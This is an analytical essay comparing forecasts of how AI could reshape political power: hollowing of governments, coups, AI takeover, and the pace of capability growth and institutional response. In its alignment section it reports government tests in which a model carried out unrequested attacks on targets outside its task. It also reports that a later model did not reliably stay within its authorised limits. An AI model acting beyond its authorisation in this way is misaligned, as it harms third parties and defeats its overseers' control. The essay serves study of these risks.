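Two analysts can agree about what happened in every country and still report different odds. One who classifies each country by its first change would report a 40% chance of hollowing and a 3% chance of a coup, while one who classifies each by how it ended up would report 32% and 11%. Adding the 40 hollowed-out countries to the 11 coups would give 51, although only 43 countries suffered either, because eight suffered both and would be counted twice.

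If reforms kept 20 of those 40 countries from being hollowed out, the number of coups would fall from 11 to eight, even if the reforms did nothing specifically to prevent coups. So an estimate for one pathway can depend on what a government does about another pathway.

Analysts would still disagree if they all used the same definitions and deadlines, because they expect different answers to five questions.

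### How fast will capabilities grow?

Fast growth makes a contested transition more likely, because a short lead could become decisive before governments react. Slow growth makes the tool pathway more likely, though it also gives hollowing time to develop. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect fast growth, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to take decades.

Forecasts made in 2026 for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) differ by almost 20 years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the July 2026 forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032. Definitions may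 explain part of the gap, since the panel's definition requires AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Recent measurements support the faster forecasts. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, AI would progress from tasks that take 16 hours of skilled work to tasks that take a working month, about 170 hours, in 14 or 15 months. At the average rate from 2019 to 2025, when the length doubled about every seven months, this would take two years. But METR, which makes the underlying measurements, considers them unreliable above 16 hours.

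Some of the scenarios are already out of date. In the second CIGI scenario, AI agents can complete coding tasks by 2030 that take an expert several hours or days, but METR's results suggest that AI could do some of this in 2026. In the "Plateau" scenario, investors lose interest by 2030, but Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about $725 billion that year, mostly on AI infrastructure. Progress could still slow, and Ord said in a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

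### Will governments still need human workers?

Analysts disagree about whether people's work will remain necessary. If it does, people keep much of their leverage over governments, which makes the tool pathway more likely. If it does not, hollowing becomes more likely, and coups become easier because plotters need fewer people. Duvenaud, Drago and Laine think AI could remove this leverage, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep essential jobs. Duvenaud complains that most economists assume machines will make workers more productive and do not seriously model the possibility that machines will replace them.

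AI researchers' answers are inconsistent. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, they gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the wording of the question seems to have shifted the forecast by about 70 years.

Evidence from the job market is also inconclusive. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This could be an early sign of replacement or could remain limited to junior jobs. Rising living standards would not refute Duvenaud, because he expects a long comfortable period before people have to compete with machines for land or energy. A better test would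 be whether workers can still win concessions by withdrawing their labour.

### Will alignment succeed?

AI takeover is more likely if attempts to align AI fail. Success would remove most of that danger but leave hollowing and coups possible. It would also make abdication more attractive, because people would have better reasons to trust the AI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota doubt that people could control a superintelligence built by 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic because they think control does not depend on alignment alone.

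The newest test results are worrying but hard to interpret. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) describes tests of an early version of OpenAI's model with its cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of the simulations, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. The newer model may have been more likely to start such attacks, or just better at completing them.

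Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. This shows that a developer can notice a problem and hold back a product because of it, but also that alignment remained unsolved in one of the world's most advanced AI systems.

### Will one group gain a decisive lead?

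If one group gains a decisive lead in AI, a coup becomes more likely, or an AI takeover if the group cannot control its system. Without that lead, power may remain divided, but competition could still cause hollowing or a war between states. *AI-Enabled Coups* emphasises the danger of one group keeping the best systems to itself. Duvenaud expects competition to continue, so he gives lasting domination by one power only a 5% to 10% chance.

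The Centre for Future Generations defines a clear front-runner as a developer at least one year ahead of every competitor. Public evidence from 2026 does not point to a front-runner by that standard. On 7 September, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked models from Anthropic and OpenAI joint first on its index of AI capabilities. But such rankings mostly cover released models. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by a model it had not released, according to The Next Web. A company that wanted to hide a lead would have no reason to publish such papers, so outsiders might learn of the lead too late.

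### Will institutions respond in time?

An effective response makes the tool pathway more likely. Without one, any other pathway already under way can continue. *Why do we need social singularity?* is fairly hopeful that the response will be effective, except in the case of an AI takeover. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise human oversight and job protection, then find that competition with other countries leaves them no workable way to deliver.

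In the European "Diplomacy" scenario, a major AI incident sharply slows the growth of training. The real response to the Hugging Face attack was much smaller, since OpenAI's pauses were short and no government required them. Other companies might not pause. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The EU's new enforcement powers are stronger evidence that governments can respond, though they are largely untested.

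All of this evidence concerns dangers that people can see. A parliament's gradual loss of influence is harder to notice than an attack on a company because it has no date or victim. Duvenaud says that Deger Turan, who runs Metaculus and co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, is working with others on an index that could reveal such a decline. The index would be especially useful if it warned voters while they could still change policy.

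### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best AI score on a set of difficult mathematics problems a year later. He reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that the forecasters expected about 13%, but the best system scored 50%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that the median expert on its panel still seemed to be substantially underestimating progress.

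Predictions about work, by contrast, have often expected change too soon. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Radiologists are still in demand a decade later. AI often improves faster than experts expect on well-defined tests, while jobs and institutions change more slowly.

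This record is a reason to take short timelines more seriously than the superforecasters' medians suggest, and to doubt claims that governments will change as quickly as test scores do. It helps much less in judging who is right about catastrophe, because when the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's early results in 2025, it found essentially no relationship between participants' accuracy and how much risk they saw from AI.

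Forecasting political change decades ahead is harder still. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 political and economic experts over about 20 years. Their accuracy fell towards chance about five years out, and most estimates for the pathways extend at least 40 years.

Duvenaud and several colleagues are trying to test long-range forecasts without waiting decades for the results. They are training a language model only on text written before 1930, so they can compare its predictions of 1940 headlines with what happened. If a method works on the past, they could use it with a current model to forecast 2035. But even a method that could have predicted the politics of the 1930s might fail in a world where governments no longer need human workers or soldiers, because no period in the model's training data would resemble that world.
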